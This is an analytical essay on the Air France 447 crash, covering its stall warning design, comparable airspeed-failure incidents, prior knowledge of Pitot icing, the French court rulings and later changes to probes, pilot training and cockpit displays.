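The 60-knot rule could reverse the meaning of the warning for a pilot who was trying to recover:

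1. The pilot pushes the stick forward and the nose drops.
2. The angle of attack decreases and the measured speed rises.
3. The angle-of-attack values become valid again. They are still at least 35 degrees, far above any threshold, so the warning sounds.
4. If the pilot then pulls back, the angle increases, the measured speed falls, the values become invalid and the warning stops.

A pilot who used the alarm to judge his inputs would have learned that pushing was wrong and pulling was right.

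The BEA's evidence that the pilot flying's inputs started and stopped the warning is more limited than popular accounts suggest. It found that the warning restarted ten times after 2 h 11 min 45. At about 2 h 12 min 17 he made nose-down inputs, after which the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. The warning also coincided twice with a nose-up input, from 2 h 12 min 52 to 57 and from 2 h 13 min 52 to 2 h 14 min 02. In the BEA's analysis, he appears to have reacted to the alarm by raising the nose, which silenced it. The BEA does not match each of the other restarts with a particular input.

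Two coincidences out of ten are also fairly weak evidence of a reaction. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported from the recorder traces that the pilot's inputs in the last three minutes were mainly nose-up. The elevators, which raise and lower the nose, stayed at least 15 degrees nose-up throughout that time. If he was pulling most of the time, some restarts would have coincided with a pull by chance.

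The reversal probably did not decide the outcome. By about 2 h 12 the angle of attack averaged around 40 degrees, and the investigators thought that only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. The reversal more plausibly made things harder for the Captain, who had not seen how the stall began and had to work out what was happening while the alarm kept starting and stopping amid the C-chord and his colleagues' voices.

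### Missing data treated as good news

A stall warning system can have a safe angle of attack reading, a dangerous one, or no usable reading. The warning on Air France 447 had only two outputs, sound and silence, and its designers used silence for both a safe angle and a missing reading. It was reasonable to check whether the data were valid, but a failed check should not have produced the same output as a safe angle.

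The A330's main speed display handled missing data better than its stall warning did. When a displayed speed becomes invalid, which happens below 30 knots, a flag reading "SPD" replaces it, so the pilot knows that the measurement is missing. The BEA describes no such flag for the stall warning. At a measured speed of 45 knots, the display could still show the speed but the stall warning could not work, and the pilots had no direct indication that it was unavailable.

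The designers made a similar choice about Mach number. If no Mach number is valid, the computer uses the threshold for speeds below Mach 0.3, which is the least likely to trigger a warning because it is the highest. The computer's rules make a warning more likely when it has several valid measurements and less likely when measurements are missing.

Losing the data was not evidence that the stall had ended. The warning had just sounded for 54 seconds, and no measurement had shown the angle of attack returning to a safe value. Once triggered in flight, a warning could continue until a valid measurement showed that the angle was safe again. This would have removed the reversal, because pulling back would no longer have stopped the warning.

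But if a faulty sensor set off such an alarm and then failed completely, the pilots could not stop it by flying correctly, and they would have more reason to distrust the next one. A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would avoid that problem, though it would give the crew another message to read when they already had too many. The investigators did not choose between designs, but they recommended a review of how the warning should work at very low measured speeds.

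## How other crews handled the same failure

Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. Investigators found that almost none of them had responded as the manuals expected, though their aircraft stayed under control. This makes flight 447 look less like the failure of one crew.

### Thirteen flights without reliable airspeed

The BEA studied thirteen such events in detail. Four happened at Air France, four at Qatar Airways, two at the Brazilian airline TAM, two at Air Caraïbes Atlantique, and one at Northwest. All thirteen aircraft were flying on instruments in turbulence between 34,000 and 39,000 ft. Many recorders kept only one or two of the three airspeeds and three angles of attack, and some did not store the stall warning.

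The autopilot disconnected by itself on every flight. The flight controls changed to alternate law and, on twelve of the thirteen flights, stayed in it until the end. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 ft, except in five deliberate descents after a stall warning, one of which was 3,500 ft. Every crew later re-engaged the autopilot and autothrust.

The speed failure on flight 447 was not unusually long. On one of the thirteen flights, the recorded speed was continuously invalid for 3 minutes 20 seconds, about three times as long as the entire failure on flight 447.

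The stall warning sounded on nine of the thirteen flights, and possibly on more, since the recordings have gaps. According to the BEA, alternate law, cruising speed and turbulence explain all of these warnings, and only one followed a distinct movement of the controls. On the other flights, turbulence had pushed the angle of attack over the threshold, so the warning would probably have stopped once the gust passed. On flight 447, the pilot's nose-up inputs triggered the warning.

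### The procedure nobody used

The investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which tells pilots to switch off the automatic systems and set known values of pitch and thrust. They had to work this out from indirect evidence:

- The flight directors reappeared, so the pilots had apparently not switched them off.
- Thrust stayed where the autothrust had left it for dozens of seconds, so nobody had promptly set it by hand.
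- No crew tried to set the pitch of 5 degrees that the procedure called for.

The first clue is weaker for the four Air France flights because the airline's version of the procedure did not remind crews who judged the flight to be safe to switch off the automatic systems. The other two clues do not depend on that wording.

Four of the thirteen crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed. Two thought the angles of attack were inconsistent, and two considered the speeds "erroneous" rather than "unreliable".

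In the BEA's comparison of seventeen crews' accounts, many pilots had doubted the stall warning. Two of the seventeen events were among the thirteen in the other study, so the two studies cover 28 flights. The seventeen crews had rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some said that so many warnings made it hard to choose a procedure, and others saw no use for this one because they were sure that the speeds were wrong. Air France's emergency manoeuvre was titled "IAS douteuse", meaning doubtful airspeed, and a pilot whose displayed speed has just dropped by 200 knots may have no doubt that it is wrong. These pilots took the title as a condition for using the procedure and concluded that it did not apply.

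Some of the seventeen crews dealt with pitch and thrust first. This was much of the procedure's purpose, so a crew could partly achieve it without opening the manual. The thirteen crews did something similar, either holding the cruise attitude or descending to widen their margins.

### Why the flights survived anyway

For the first minute or so after the autopilot disconnects, an A330 pilot does not need to know his speed if he does very little. Even in alternate law, moving the stick fore and aft commands a load factor (lift as a multiple of weight), so the aircraft roughly holds level flight when the stick is centred.

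Leaving the stick centred works only while the engines produce enough thrust. When the autothrust disconnects by itself, a function called thrust lock holds the engines at their last setting until a pilot moves the levers. Flight 447 had been slowing down when its autothrust disconnected, so its engines' fan speed was locked at 84% of the reference value, when level flight needed 95%. An aircraft left at that setting loses speed with the stick centred, and the BEA notes that in this control law it would eventually stall. Thrust lock lasted more than a minute on five of the thirteen flights before the crews set the thrust themselves.

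Airbus's safety analysis classed a sudden loss of several airspeeds as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity, on the principle that crews would be trained in a procedure for it. The thirteen safe outcomes are weak support for that classification and almost no evidence of how well the procedure worked, because apparently none of the crews used it. The aircraft's stability, the short duration of the icing and the pilots' moderate inputs protected those flights. A tally of incidents and accidents would miss this, since it would record only thirteen failures and no losses.

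A flight in 2003 had already shown that not every crew could be relied on to make moderate inputs. For that reason, the fact that other flights ended safely, whatever made them safe, is not a good defence of the classification.

### TAM, November 2003

On 12 November 2003 a TAM A330-200 was at 36,000 ft when at least two of its Pitot probes iced up. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. These inputs set off the stall warning several times, and the crew responded by pushing their sticks hard forward.

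Over the next four minutes, the load factor swung between 1.96 g, at which people feel almost twice their normal weight, and −0.26 g, at which anything loose, including a passenger without a seat belt, rises towards the ceiling. The nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees, about the angle at which deterrent buffet occurred in Airbus's later tests. But the altitude varied by less than 600 ft.

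The load factor on flight 447 peaked at 1.6 g, so the TAM crew's handling was in some ways rougher. On both flights, a startled pilot first pulled back on the stick. When the stall warning sounded, the TAM pilots lowered the nose, but the pilot of flight 447 kept returning to nose-up inputs.

The BEA found the first excessive pull on flight 447 fairly easy to understand, but it could not establish why the pilot kept pulling. Its human factors group asked whether another crew would have done the same. Other crews also missed the procedure, doubted the stall warning and, in at least one case, pulled hard on the controls when the autopilot disconnected, but there is no sign that any of them kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled.

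### What thirteen flights can and cannot show

The investigators limited the thirteen events to those for which they had a crew report, recorded flight data and the aircraft's own maintenance report. The rule was reasonable, but it excluded the TAM flight, the roughest they describe, because they had no crew report for it.

It also meant that the thirteen could not include a crash, because a crew killed in a crash cannot file a report. The seventeen accounts have the same limitation. None of the 28 flights ended in an accident, but the selection method would have excluded any that did.

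There is probably a bias in the other direction too, because a crew whose speed reading flickered for only a few seconds may not have reported it. The BEA knew of several more events but had too little information to study them. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten operators told Airbus of sixteen cruise incidents that Airbus could attribute to blocked probes, while the thirteen flights came from only five airlines. Nobody can count the unreported events, so there is no reliable total from which to calculate an accident rate.

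Even a random sample of thirteen flights would be too small to show that the risk of a crash was low. If one such event in five ended in a crash, thirteen flights in a row would still end safely about 5% of the time. If one in ten did, the same would be true of 28 flights. Nobody believes the risk was that high, but these flights alone could not have ruled it out.

The same thirteen flights are much stronger evidence about the procedure. If half of all crews normally applied it, the chance that none of thirteen would do so is about 1 in 8,000. The crews were not fully independent, since some had the same employer and training, and the second study did find rare uses of the procedure. But the two studies are very hard to reconcile with the idea that most crews did what the manuals expected.

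### Indonesia AirAsia 8501

The later crash of Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 ended in much the same way as Air France 447, but without any ice in the probes. The Airbus A320 was flying from Surabaya to Singapore on 28 December 2014 when it crashed into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the first fault to cracked solder in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move at high speed.

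The unit failed four times in about a quarter of an hour. The first three times, the crew followed the ECAM instructions and switched two computers off and on again, one by one. After the fourth failure both computers lost electrical power, 17 seconds apart. KNKT concluded that someone had probably reset their circuit breakers, because the recorded data matched a reset three days earlier, when the same captain had seen an engineer reset the breakers on the ground. These breakers were not on the list of breakers that pilots were allowed to reset in flight.

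The autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The rudder also moved 2 degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled left at 6 degrees a second. Neither pilot touched his stick for nine seconds, and by then the aircraft had banked to 54 degrees.

The copilot flying the aircraft then pulled back and rolled to the right, overcorrected to the left, and kept pulling. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 ft a minute. He moved the stick forward for two seconds after the first stall warning, which stopped, and then pulled again. The aircraft stalled, and its angle of attack was around 40 degrees for most of the fall.

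| | TAM, 2003 | Air France 447, 2009 | Indonesia AirAsia 8501, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cause of the disconnection | Iced Pitot probes | Iced Pitot probes | Power lost to two computers |
| First pitch input | Nose-up, one stick to its limit | Nose-up | Nose-up, after nine seconds |
| Response to the stall warning | Strong nose-down inputs | Full thrust, further nose-up inputs | Brief nose-down inputs, then nose-up |
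| Change in altitude before any fall | Under 600 ft | Climb of about 3,000 ft | Climb of about 6,500 ft |
| Highest angle of attack | 10° | More than 40° | 48° |

The AirAsia crew had good airspeed readings when they took over. In KNKT's data, the main and standby speeds were then within about five knots of each other. This suggests that a sudden handover at high altitude in alternate law can be dangerous even when the displayed airspeed is reliable, though the steep bank and offset rudder made the AirAsia crew's task harder than the flight 447 crew's.

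Their stall warning was also more dependable. Apart from a one-second gap, it sounded continuously from shortly after the climb began until the end of the recording, and the crew still did not recover. The on-and-off warning on flight 447 surely made matters worse, but a continuous one may not have saved the aircraft.

KNKT suggests another reason the pilots may not have recognised the stall is that pilots practise stalls with the nose high. For much of the AirAsia aircraft's fall, its wings and nose were nearly level while it lost about 12,000 ft a minute.

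The captain of flight 447 was resting when the autopilot disconnected. The AirAsia captain, who had 20,537 flying hours, was on duty as the PNF but did not overcome the copilot's nose-up input. He may have been out of his seat at first, since the breakers for one of the two computers were behind the copilot's seat, and his stick first moved about 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He told the copilot to "pull down", which is contradictory on an aircraft where pulling the stick raises the nose. When he used his own stick, he pushed slightly forward while the copilot pulled almost fully back. The computers add the two pilots' inputs, so the combined command was still nose-up. A voice message normally warns of dual inputs, but the stall warning suppressed it.

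One crash cannot show how often such a handover goes wrong, since investigators study a flight like this one because it crashed. On 19 December 2014, the rudder limiter on the same aircraft failed 22 times in two flights, and each time, in contrast to the thirteen, the crew reset it with the procedure on the ECAM. Those faults were minor and the crews did not have to take over the controls, so their task was much easier. But they could also read the fault and the required actions on their screen. On flight 447, no ECAM message in the first minute told the pilots that the airspeeds were unreliable, and they had to think of the procedure themselves.

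## What was known before the crash, and who was held responsible

Blocked pressure sensors had caused fatal crashes decades before 2009. In 2001 the DGAC, France's civil aviation authority, ordered one model of Pitot probe removed from the A330. In the nine months before flight 447 crashed, Airbus, Air France and two regulators corresponded about ice in the probes and concluded that the aircraft were safe to fly. A French appeal court ruled in 2026 that Airbus's and Air France's handling of the problem was criminal, and both companies said they would appeal.

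### Earlier crashes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 left New York without switching on the probe heating, and ice blocked the probes. When ice completely seals a probe, it traps the pressure inside, so the computed speed rises as the aircraft climbs into thinner air. The crew saw 405 knots and mistook the stall warning for the buffet caused by flying too fast. They tried to slow down, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. American investigators then recommended teaching pilots to rely on pitch when the airspeed displays are unreliable, which was still the core of the A330's procedure 35 years later.

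In February 1996, a Birgenair Boeing 757 crashed off the Dominican Republic after insects had probably blocked one of its probes. Investigators asked for a specific warning of unreliable airspeed. Eight months later, an Aeroperú 757 crashed off Lima because maintenance workers had left tape over its static pressure sensors. According to the BEA, many crews at Aeroperú and elsewhere had still not received information that they should have been given urgently after the Birgenair crash.

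All three emergencies began during take-off or the climb. Airbus gave about ten talks on unreliable airspeed at its airline conferences between 1998 and 2008, and the incidents it analysed there also occurred mainly during take-off, climb, descent and landing. Ice in the probes at cruising altitude could easily look like a milder version of a known problem.

### Certification tests and probe models

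European certification rules required probes to work in clouds of supercooled water, up to 30,000 ft and down to −40 °C, but did not require any tests in ice crystals. Flight 447 was above 30,000 ft, among ice crystals.

From 1995, Airbus set a stricter standard than the law required. Only ten of its 26 test points covered the legal minimum, and some of the others used ice crystals with an assumed diameter of 1 mm. But no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft meets, and scientists knew too little about clouds above 30,000 ft to judge how realistic the tests were.

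| Probe | Introduced on the A330 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Goodrich 0851GR | Original equipment | DGAC ordered its replacement by the end of 2003 |
| Goodrich 0851HL | Certified November 1996 | Permitted replacement |
| Thales C16195AA | Certified April 1998 | Permitted replacement, and the model on flight 447 |
| Thales C16195BA | Certified April 2007 | Airbus recommended it from September 2007 |

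The DGAC issued its order after several airlines reported lost or fluctuating speeds on A330s, which the analysis at the time attributed to a probable cause of ice crystals or water. Yet in April 2009 Airbus told Air France that ice-crystal icing was a new phenomenon that the developers of the newest Thales probe had not considered. This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 analysis or with Airbus's own crystal tests, unless Airbus meant crystals in far greater quantities than the tests assumed.

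Airbus's advice about the newest probe also changed. The September 2007 bulletin recommended the probe but did not require it, and said it performed better in severe icing. In autumn 2008 Airbus told Air France that the probe was unlikely to help with ice crystals, and a revised bulletin that November dropped the icing claim. In February 2009 Thales tested the two models side by side and found that the newer one performed better in the icing conditions Thales could produce.

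### Air France's nine reports

Air France had seen no such problem on its long-haul fleet in 2007, so it chose to fit the newer probe only when an old one failed. From May 2008 to March 2009, its A330 and A340 crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise. Seven of the reports mentioned the stall warning. Two captains said the failure could be destabilising, partly because the crew had to work out what was happening. After the accident, Air France searched its flight data and found six more cases that no pilot had described in a safety report.

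Air France asked Airbus about the causes of the probe problems and possible remedies in September and October 2008. It suggested the Goodrich probe in November because it seemed more reliable, and asked again for a definitive solution on 3 April 2009. Airbus had answered in the autumn that no probe could remove the risk entirely and that its probes far exceeded the legal requirements.

When Airbus sent Air France the Thales results on 15 April, the airline decided to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet. Its safety meeting closed the matter on 19 May, a week before the first batch of new probes arrived on 26 May. Mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May. The aircraft that crashed two days later still had the older model.

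Air Caraïbes had acted sooner. After two events, its director wrote to the DGAC in 2008 that he was replacing the probes on all the airline's A330s, so the evidence available that year was enough for at least one airline to act on. An Associated Press investigation after the crash found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). It is not certain that the newer probe would have stayed clear of ice on 1 June, because Thales could not recreate every real condition in its tests.

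### How the failure stayed "major"

Certification rules set an acceptable probability for each class of failure. Airbus classed a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as "major", which determined how often it was allowed to happen. The classification also meant that Airbus did not have to notify the regulator of such an event and could close the case internally.

The classification depended on the assumption that crews would receive training in the procedure and would therefore keep control, which would limit the consequences.

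If the crew does not respond as trained, the same failure comes close to what European guidance called an "unsafe condition", which included a workload so heavy that a crew "cannot be relied upon" to do its tasks accurately. The failure's rating as "major" or worse therefore depended on whether crews could be relied upon to respond as trained.

The earlier incidents could have tested this classification. Airbus analysed the sixteen cases in cruise that airlines had reported to it and concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed, so the classification stayed the same. Airbus considered the pilots' actions to some extent, linking the stall warning to a crew's control inputs in three cases. But the BEA found that this feedback never showed how often crews failed to apply the procedure. The aircraft had landed safely without large deviations, and Airbus, Air France and the authorities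 took the existence of a procedure to mean that the risk was under control.

Nobody was responsible for checking the assumption about crews. EASA, the European regulator, assumed that pilots had basic handling skills and the necessary training, and certification did not consider the exercises airlines actually ran. A 2004 evaluation of the A330 included no call for specific training in such failures. The DGAC mostly checked that Air France complied with the rules, and its inspectors observed roughly one Air France flight in 4,000.

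Air France already had some contrary evidence. An internal review in 2006 found that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills and that pilots sometimes misjudged how serious a system failure was. The airline restructured its training courses in response. The BEA does not describe anyone comparing the review's findings with the "major" classification.

EASA took over the A330 files in November 2005, when it learned of one case from 2003. It heard of no others on the A330 or A340 until September 2008, when the DGAC forwarded the Air Caraïbes letter and asked whether EASA would make the newer probe mandatory. In December Airbus told EASA of 17 cases since 2003, nine of them in 2008, but could not explain the increase. On 30 March 2009 EASA replied to the DGAC that the events were still classed as "major" and that the probes did not have to be changed. It asked Airbus for an annual review.

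These decisions have a reasonable defence, since every flight had landed and the DGAC, which received about 7,000 safety reports a year from Air France alone, needed some way of sorting them. The response to the increase in cases is harder to excuse. A severity class permits a failure only up to a certain frequency, and nobody could be confident that this one was within its limit while cases were rising for unknown reasons.

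### What pilots were told about the warning

At its 2008 conference, Airbus spoke to airlines about the startle effect of losing airspeed readings and the risk of stalling at high altitude. Airbus and Air France told line pilots less. A bulletin Airbus added to its operating manual in 2004 listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false airspeed. Air France's note to its A330 and A340 pilots on 6 November 2008 described six events and reported that crews had felt no approach to a stall although the stall warning had sounded. It gave four general recommendations but did not repeat the unreliable-airspeed procedure or explain when to use it.

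A pilot who had learned all this would probably have expected a false stall warning when the probes iced over. But in the six incidents where Airbus found that the warning had sounded, the recorded angle of attack justified it. Nobody knows whether the crew of flight 447 remembered either document.

### An acquittal and then a conviction

Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, as Airbus (2026) pointed out after its later conviction. The case still went to trial in 2022, and in April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the court found imprudence and negligence and recognised the companies' civil liability, but ruled that no one had shown with certainty that these faults caused the crash.

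Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed. On 26 November 2025, during the second trial, they asked for convictions (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). They argued that the companies were criminally liable despite the pilots' errors, according to Zougmore (2026), in *Crash du Rio-Paris : Air France et Airbus condamnés en appel*.

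On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), or less than €1,000 per death.

The appeal court mainly criticized the 2023 judgment for considering the pilots' actions in isolation from what led to them. In the appeal judges' account, Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor failures were and had not properly informed the airlines' crews. Air France had not trained its pilots for the situation or informed them adequately. The crew was therefore unprepared for what the court called an "extremely complex failure" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). In the court's view, the pilots' actions contributed to the crash but did not break the chain of causation.

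A more detailed summary from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) describes Airbus's contribution to the situation that made the deaths possible as indirect but certain. I think this wording explains much of the disagreement between the two courts. It is very hard to prove that better training or newer probes would have saved this aircraft, but much easier to prove that the companies helped put an unprepared crew in that situation. The BEA's finding that other crews had not used the procedure either is good evidence that they did.

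The court could have convicted the companies for an indirect but certain contribution to the crash, whatever it thought of the pilots. It went further and called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them", although the court did not rule out that they had made errors.

Airbus and Air France had both blamed pilot error, and Airbus described the crew's behaviour as erratic. Their argument has solid factual support, since the aircraft was flyable when the autopilot disconnected, a procedure existed, and other crews in the same situation had kept control. After the verdict, Airbus's lawyer said the ruling had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety". Air France said it regretted the conviction and noted that earlier decisions had cleared it of criminal liability.

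Danièle Lamy, who lost her son and heads a French victims' association, praised the court for placing safety above economic considerations. But Nelson Faria Marinho, who also lost a son and leads a Brazilian association, told AP that justice had still not been done and that he wanted the executives of the time to go to prison. The pilots' union SNPL (2026) welcomed the decision with "gravity and satisfaction". According to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447 : Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel*, the union had joined the case as a civil party from the start to contest the idea that the pilots alone were responsible.

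Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts. No ruling had been reported by early October 2026, so the convictions could still be overturned. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported that on 28 September a Paris criminal court fined Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over the crash of Air Algérie 5017. In both cases, the airline was convicted even though the pilots had failed to recover from a stall.

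### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish draws partly on flight 447 to argue that the human nearest an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This can happen without anyone intending it. An earlier Slate article on the idea, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), called flight 447 the "clearest example".

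Elish gives several reasons why blame moves towards the pilots. American news reports led with the crew's loss of control and left the known probe problem for later paragraphs. American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much the automation flies it. Under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the human can be counted as having malfunctioned.

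The certification argument is the strongest of these, even though the document she cites for it is American guidance for small aircraft, which did not govern the A330. The sixteen incident reviews are better evidence for it. Each found that the systems had worked as designed, which left only the crew to blame for any remaining problem.

Her account of the news coverage fits flight 447 less well. She expects the operator to be blamed immediately after a highly publicised accident. But the first evidence pointed to a problem with the airspeed readings, and the pilots' actions came to light only two years later. The headlines she quotes date from 2012, three years after the crash.

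She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians were not blamed.

Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, so the French judgments cannot refute it. But she also suggests that such perceptions can influence formal decisions. The 2023 acquittal partly fits this idea, because the companies' faults had no criminal consequences. However, it did not convict or formally blame the pilots, and it left the companies liable in civil law. The 2026 judgment is close to the opposite of a crumple zone, because it placed all the responsibility on the companies rather than the pilots.

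Many people in and around aviation would find that judgment too generous to the crew. The French travel trade publication TourMaG also carried an article whose headline quoted the view that the crews' responsibility was total and damning. Airlines pay pilots partly for the rare occasions when the automation disconnects, and pilots learn to recover from a stall in light aircraft before they fly an airliner. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot be held accountable to society in the same way. If pilots never had to answer for errors made under pressure, it would be unclear what their authority over the aircraft meant.

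I don't think this conflicts with convicting the companies, because finding one party responsible doesn't by itself make another less responsible. A pilot can be answerable for holding the nose up through a stall warning while his employer is guilty of leaving him unprepared for it. How harshly to judge him depends on how much preparation he had, which is why the lack of suitable training matters so much to the appeal court's reasoning.

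The safety classification also weakens the companies' defence. The "major" label was justified only if training made crews reliable at this task, so a qualified crew's failure was evidence against the training or the label as well as the crew.

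## Changes to probes, training and cockpits, and proposals for a better handover

After the crash, the BEA made 41 safety recommendations. Eighteen of them concern flight recorders, search and rescue, or communication with air traffic control, so they would help after a crash rather than prevent one. For example, an international standard now requires recorder beacons to transmit for at least 90 days. The other 23 cover probe certification, pilot training, cockpit displays, and how airlines and regulators learn from incidents.

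Many of the 23 recommendations reflect a criticism of how the industry plans for failures. Designers assume that a crew will first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, which leads them to the right procedure. But a crew that no longer understands what is happening can lose the ability to do either, and the safety model is then in what the BEA calls "common failure mode". Similarly, three probes that look like separate protections can all fail because they ice up in the same cloud.

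EASA's *2013 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* contains the European regulator's replies to ten of the 41 recommendations and marks all ten as closed. According to the website aviationreporting.eu, investigators generally close a recommendation when they expect no further reply, so a closed recommendation has not necessarily been carried out.

### Better probes and stricter icing rules

Air France had replaced all its older Thales probes by 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash. EASA then banned that model from the A330 and A340 and required at least two of each aircraft's three probes to come from Goodrich. The third could be a newer Thales probe. The trade site Airport Technology reported that the changes would affect about 200 of roughly 1,000 aircraft, since the rest already had Goodrich probes.

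If two probes are clear, the computers can outvote a third that has iced up. EASA's order, issued as a precaution, therefore depends on the Goodrich probes staying clear in clouds that block the Thales ones. Mixing two designs might also make it less likely that all three ice up together, but Air France lost that possible advantage by February 2010, when it finished fitting Goodrich probes in all three positions.

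Simply comparing incident counts before and after the change would not show how much it helped, because airlines reported more of these events after the crash drew attention to them.

The BEA also wanted EASA to study high-altitude clouds and then rewrite the certification tests, which had not required ice crystals. EASA agreed, but its first draft of the new conditions was meant for engines. A review found the draft too mild for Pitot probes, which are more sensitive than engines to short peaks in crystal concentration. A short peak can overwhelm a probe's heater even if the heater copes easily with the average concentration.

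EASA added test conditions for probes. It applied equivalent requirements to every new large aircraft whose manufacturer sought certification after January 2010, and added them to its permanent rules in 2015. These requirements do little for aircraft already certified, such as the A330s then in service, which depend on the order to change probes. The ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, had also identified the probe specifications as a safety issue, but its *Pitot probe design specifications* left the matter to the BEA's recommendations.

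EASA kept the "major" classification of the failure. According to the BEA, EASA's test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the rating. This is poor evidence about airline crews, because the test pilots presumably knew which failure was coming. The earlier incidents had left little doubt that a pilot who knows what has happened can fly the aircraft, but it was still unclear how often surprised crews would respond as the classification assumed. The BEA asked EASA to require an analysis of crew behaviour after incidents in service, which would at least have produced evidence about airline crews.

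In December 2010 EASA also told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because it might suddenly pitch the aircraft up or down. The order makes sense, since autopilots had flown on matching but false speeds in two of the thirteen earlier incidents. But it also makes pilots fly by hand for longer, at high altitude and in alternate law, so their preparation matters more.

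### Training for a failure that comes as a surprise

In the summer of 2009 Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed. They flew at high altitude in alternate law, approached a stall until the warning sounded, and landed without airspeed indications. In September Airbus recommended a similar high-altitude session to airlines, including the procedure that the earlier crews had not used.

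These sessions came quickly and dealt with the same situation the crew of flight 447 had faced, but making such practice a legal requirement took much longer. In 2011 the BEA asked EASA to require regular exercises in approaching and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. The two copilots had not practised this at high altitude, although their training had met the requirements.

EASA only partly agreed. It replied that the licensing rules already covered stalls, although they did not mention high altitude. The rules for recurrent training did not explicitly mention stall recovery, but EASA said this came under "automation" in courses on crew cooperation. This reply was inadequate because a course on crew cooperation does not give pilots practice with the stick.

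EASA passed this and four of the BEA's other training recommendations to a single project on loss of control, which it launched on 20 August 2013. The project led to Regulation (EU) 2018/1974, which made upset prevention and recovery training compulsory. An upset is an unintended departure from normal pitch, bank or speed. The main requirements applied from December 2019, ten years after the accident.

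Manufacturers and regulators have also changed the stall procedure. It used to require full thrust as well as a lower angle of attack, but now pilots lower the nose first and add thrust afterwards as needed. The order matters on an aircraft like the A330, whose engines hang below the wings, because extra thrust tends to push the nose up. At high altitude the engines also have little thrust to add, so a pilot who relies on them will recover slowly or not at all.

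Surprise is difficult to train for because pilots in a simulator session expect something to fail. The BEA found that the exercises were repetitive and that crews knew them well, so nobody could tell how they would react to something unexpected. It asked for scenarios that include surprise and strong emotion, and for simulators that reproduce unusual situations more faithfully.

Engineers build a simulator's model of the aircraft largely from flight tests, which limits how faithful it can be. An unnamed source, apparently at Airbus, told FlightGlobal that none of the company's test pilots had ever been in the situation flight 447 reached after its long stall warning. A simulator that shows an A330 at an angle of attack of 40 degrees is therefore extrapolating. This matters less for the most useful training, which is in responding to the first warning, when the angle is only a few degrees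 and the data are good. But a pilot could learn the wrong lesson from a simulated deep stall that is too easy to recover from.

One of the cheapest changes was to the copilots' roles while the Captain rests. Since March 2010, the Captain of an Air France flight has had to name the relief copilot, who takes the left-hand seat and acts as PNF. The relief copilot is then in charge, monitoring and making decisions while the other copilot flies. On flight 447 the relief copilot was both in charge and flying, and when the autopilot disconnected, flying took nearly all his attention.

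Regulators still consider manual flying a problem. In June 2025 EASA (2025) revised its 2013 bulletin on the subject, which now refers to American guidance from 2022 on managing the flight path. The bulletin's recommendations are not binding on airlines.

None of this shows that trained crews do better in a real emergency. Years without a similar A330 crash would be weak evidence, because the thirteen other flights the BEA studied in detail also ended safely, even though apparently none of their crews had used the procedure. Better evidence would come from simulator tests with unannounced failures, or from flight data showing that crews now set the right pitch and thrust soon after the airspeed readings fail.

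### Displays, warnings and a substitute for airspeed

The BEA argued that only a direct display of the angle of attack would let a crew quickly recognise how close they were to a stall, and it asked EASA and the American regulator to consider requiring one. EASA decided against it because the gauge would require extra training, add to pilots' work and have little use in ordinary flying. It preferred to show the angle of attack as coloured bands on the airspeed scale, which pilots already watch. These bands can still work when the airspeed itself is invalid.

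EASA's solution is sensible because pilots under stress look at familiar instruments first. The agency admitted, however, that it chose without research data to settle the matter. The bands also have to be independent of the Pitot probes in practice as well as in principle, because the stall warning marker on flight 447's speed display disappeared when the aircraft lost reliable airspeed data.

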